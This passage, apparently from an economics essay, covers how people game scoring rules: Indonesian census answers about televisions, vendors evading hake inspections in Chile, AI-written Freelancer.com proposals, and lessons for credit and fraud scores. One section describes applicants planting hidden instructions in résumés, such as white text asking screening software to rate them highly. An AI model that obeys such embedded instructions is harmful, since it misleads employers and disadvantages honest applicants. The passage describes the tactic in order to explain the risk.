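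Officials had held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would help determine benefits, so households could guess that owning a television might count against them. The final formula didn't use any of the four new questions.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked people what they owned. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report having one. Only 11% of households reported one, so this was a fall of about 15%. A year later the difference had disappeared. The questions about rooms, toilets and SIM cards had no detectable effect on answers in either survey.

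Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a market research firm to find out whether people had stopped buying televisions or had only stopped reporting them. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to explain the survey result. They didn't fall, and the data rule out a decline of more than about 4%. The researchers conclude that at least 96% of the change was in what people reported.

This is good evidence that a secret formula with many inputs can have almost no effect on real behaviour. If households had fully understood the incentives, the loss of benefits would have acted like a 15% tax on their spending. Few people seem to have thought that an uncertain benefit, possibly years later, was worth going without a television.

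The experiment is less reassuring about accuracy. A false answer distorts a score as much as a real change in possessions does. The researchers couldn't measure how many people hid televisions during the census, because they saw only the answers to a later survey that had no effect on benefits. People had less reason to lie in that survey, so the census answers may have been less accurate.

### Fish inspections in Chile

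Each September, Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species that reproduces that month. In 2015, for the study *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), the fisheries agency sent inspectors to randomly chosen groups of street-market vendors. The fine for selling hake was $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent people posing as customers to try to buy hake.

Vendors soon found two ways round the inspectors. Some hid the fish and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and said it had been caught legally in August, and inspectors tended to let this pass. Both tricks were rare at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected markets used one of them. In uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one, the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake after inspections started.

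Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which every inspection teaches the vendor two things. Let v be her profit from selling hake, F the fine, p her estimate of the chance of an inspection, g the chance that hiding the fish will get her past an inspector, and c the cost of hiding it. Her expected gains are

selling openly: v − pF

selling secretly: v − pF(1 − g) − c.

Suppose a seller's profit is $20, the fine is $200, hiding costs $5 and she expects a 20% chance of inspection each day. If she sells openly, she loses $20 on average. If hiding works half the time, she loses $5 by selling secretly, so she obeys the ban. After a few inspections she learns where inspectors don't look, and hiding works 80% of the time. She now gains $7 by selling secretly. Even if the inspections convince her that the chance of inspection is 30%, she gains $3.

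The researchers varied the inspection schedule to see which schedule was hardest to evade. The table shows the estimated change in the share of stalls selling hake in any form, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor an information campaign.

| Inspections | Change, in percentage points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable days | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable days | −19.2 | 9.4 |
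| More than one a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| One a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |

Unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones (statistically significant, p = 0.036). The vendors moved between markets on fixed days of the week, so those who knew where inspectors would be could sell hake elsewhere. More frequent inspections seemed to backfire, perhaps because vendors learned faster, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The model predicts that frequent inspections would work better in the long run, once vendors have found all the loopholes.

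Telling customers about the ban reduced hake sales by about 13 points, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Vendors who faced only the information campaign didn't hide or freeze any fish, since neither trick helps sell hake to customers who don't want it.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

People in Colombia and Chile adapted because they learned something, whereas in hiring a signal became easier to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. They used a language model to rate how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18.

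Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored proposal was useful to employers because it took effort. The average applicant spent only a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal, but those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and did better work if hired. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. It works if good candidates can produce it more easily than weak ones, even when it has no value to the employer in itself.

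ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com added a tool that wrote a proposal with one click. The table compares applications from before ChatGPT with those from after March 2024, except in the third row, which follows the market over time.

| | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the platform's tool) |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
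| Rise in the chance of being hired for 3 more points of tailoring | 30–40% | About 10%, once the tool was available |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for 3 more points, among those hired | 5 percentage points | None |

The last row is the clearest measure of lost accuracy, because it compares the signal with the quality of the work. With the platform's tool, applicants who spent more time tended to submit less tailored proposals. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how much time an applicant had spent.

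Galdin and Silbert then simulated who would be hired if proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability are hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, partly because more able workers tend to need higher pay and lose out when applicants compete mainly on price. The researchers inferred ability from applicants' effort and prices, and they assumed that proposals carried no information about it, whereas real employers still gave proposals some weight.

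Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the weeks around the tool's launch, using over five million applications in two job categories on the same platform. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% within a month. Employers decide who gets a callback, so the fall shows how quickly they came to rely less on tailoring, with experienced employers changing the most.

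Only 17% of proposals came from the tool, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so tailoring also lost value for people who wrote their own. Employers gave more weight to work history instead, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the launch, which suggests that the short-term damage was modest. This is consistent with the simulated fall in wages, because employers had lost only part of the signal.

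### Text written for screening software

On Freelancer.com, employers read the proposals themselves, and the platform's ranking ignored the text. Many larger employers now have software read applications first. An applicant can ask a chatbot to rewrite her résumé to match the wording of a job advert, which makes her look better suited to the job without making her better at it. Goergen and colleagues found that people already present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI assessor. A chatbot can make that kind of adjustment for every application.

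Applying also takes less time, so employers have more applications to sort. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that applications on LinkedIn had risen by 45% in a year. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job received 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2026 laboratory study by Cowgill and co-authors showing that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

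Some applicants go further and plant text meant only for the software. For example, they might write an instruction to rate the candidate highly in white letters on a white background. Unlike a logistic regression, a language model processes the employer's instructions and the résumé as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions in the résumé. Planting them is therefore closer to tampering with the scoring system than to gaming a signal.

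An employer can remove invisible text before the software reads a résumé, but instructions in ordinary-looking sentences are harder to filter out. An instruction that works can also spread quickly because anyone can copy it. The Freelancer.com studies don't measure how often applicants plant such instructions or how often they succeed, so the results aren't estimates of the tactic's effect.

### Comparing the delays

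The table adds the Kenyan phone experiment for comparison.

| Case | What became known or cheaper | Who adapted | How soon | What was lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colombia | The scoring formula | Municipal officials | Within about 17 months, then growing for three years | Perhaps three million false scores |
| Indonesia | The fact that the census asked about televisions | Households | By the first survey, about six months later, and gone after another year | 15% fewer televisions reported, effect on who got benefits unknown |
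| Chile | Inspectors' schedules and blind spots | Fish vendors | Within a month | Most of the effect of predictable inspections |
| Freelancer.com | Tailored proposals | Applicants, then employers | Within a month of the tool's launch | Tailoring no longer predicted good work |
| Kenya | The payment formula | Phone users | Within six days | Error up 23% |

The delays are upper limits, and they depend on how often someone measured the behaviour. Colombian officials may have started cheating within weeks of seeing the formula, but yearly figures can't show this. The cases may also overstate how common fast adaptation is, because researchers are more likely to study a rule when there is a sharp drop in the data than when nobody games it. The Indonesian experiment is an exception, since it would have been informative whatever people did.

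### What carries over to credit and fraud scores

In the faster cases, people adapted within days or weeks of getting the information or the tool. A lender that retrains its model on a fixed schedule could therefore also check it after events such as a leak of the formula or the release of an AI tool that produces one of the model's signals. The lender would still have to wait for repayment data to measure the damage.

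The Colombian study suggests two checks that don't require waiting for defaults. A lender can count applicants just above and just below its cutoff, and it can search for batches of nearly identical records. Neither check is enough alone. The count would miss the 45,000 people with a score of 31, who were far from the cutoff, and a lender that raises credit limits gradually has no single cutoff to check. Similar records can also have an innocent explanation, such as a shared phone.

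The Colombian case also shows a weakness in models where each person must make her own effort to manipulate her score. An official who has worked out one good set of answers can reuse it for thousands of people with almost no extra effort. Loan officers, brokers and car dealers may be able to do the same for their customers, so lenders should compare results by intermediary as well as by borrower.

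The Indonesian result is most relevant to signals that are hard to change. A borrower is unlikely to move to a cheaper flat to improve her score, but she may well report a lower rent. This is a reason to score recorded payments rather than answers on a form. The result is much less relevant to account activity, because passing the same money back and forth is far easier than giving up a television.

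Fraud teams could copy the unpredictable Chilean inspections by choosing some transactions for manual review at random. They have less reason to copy the less frequent inspections, because the evidence for those is weak and checking fewer transactions would immediately let more fraud through. A payment company could instead limit what attackers learn from each check, for example by not explaining exactly why it refused a payment, but honest customers would then find it harder to correct a mistake.
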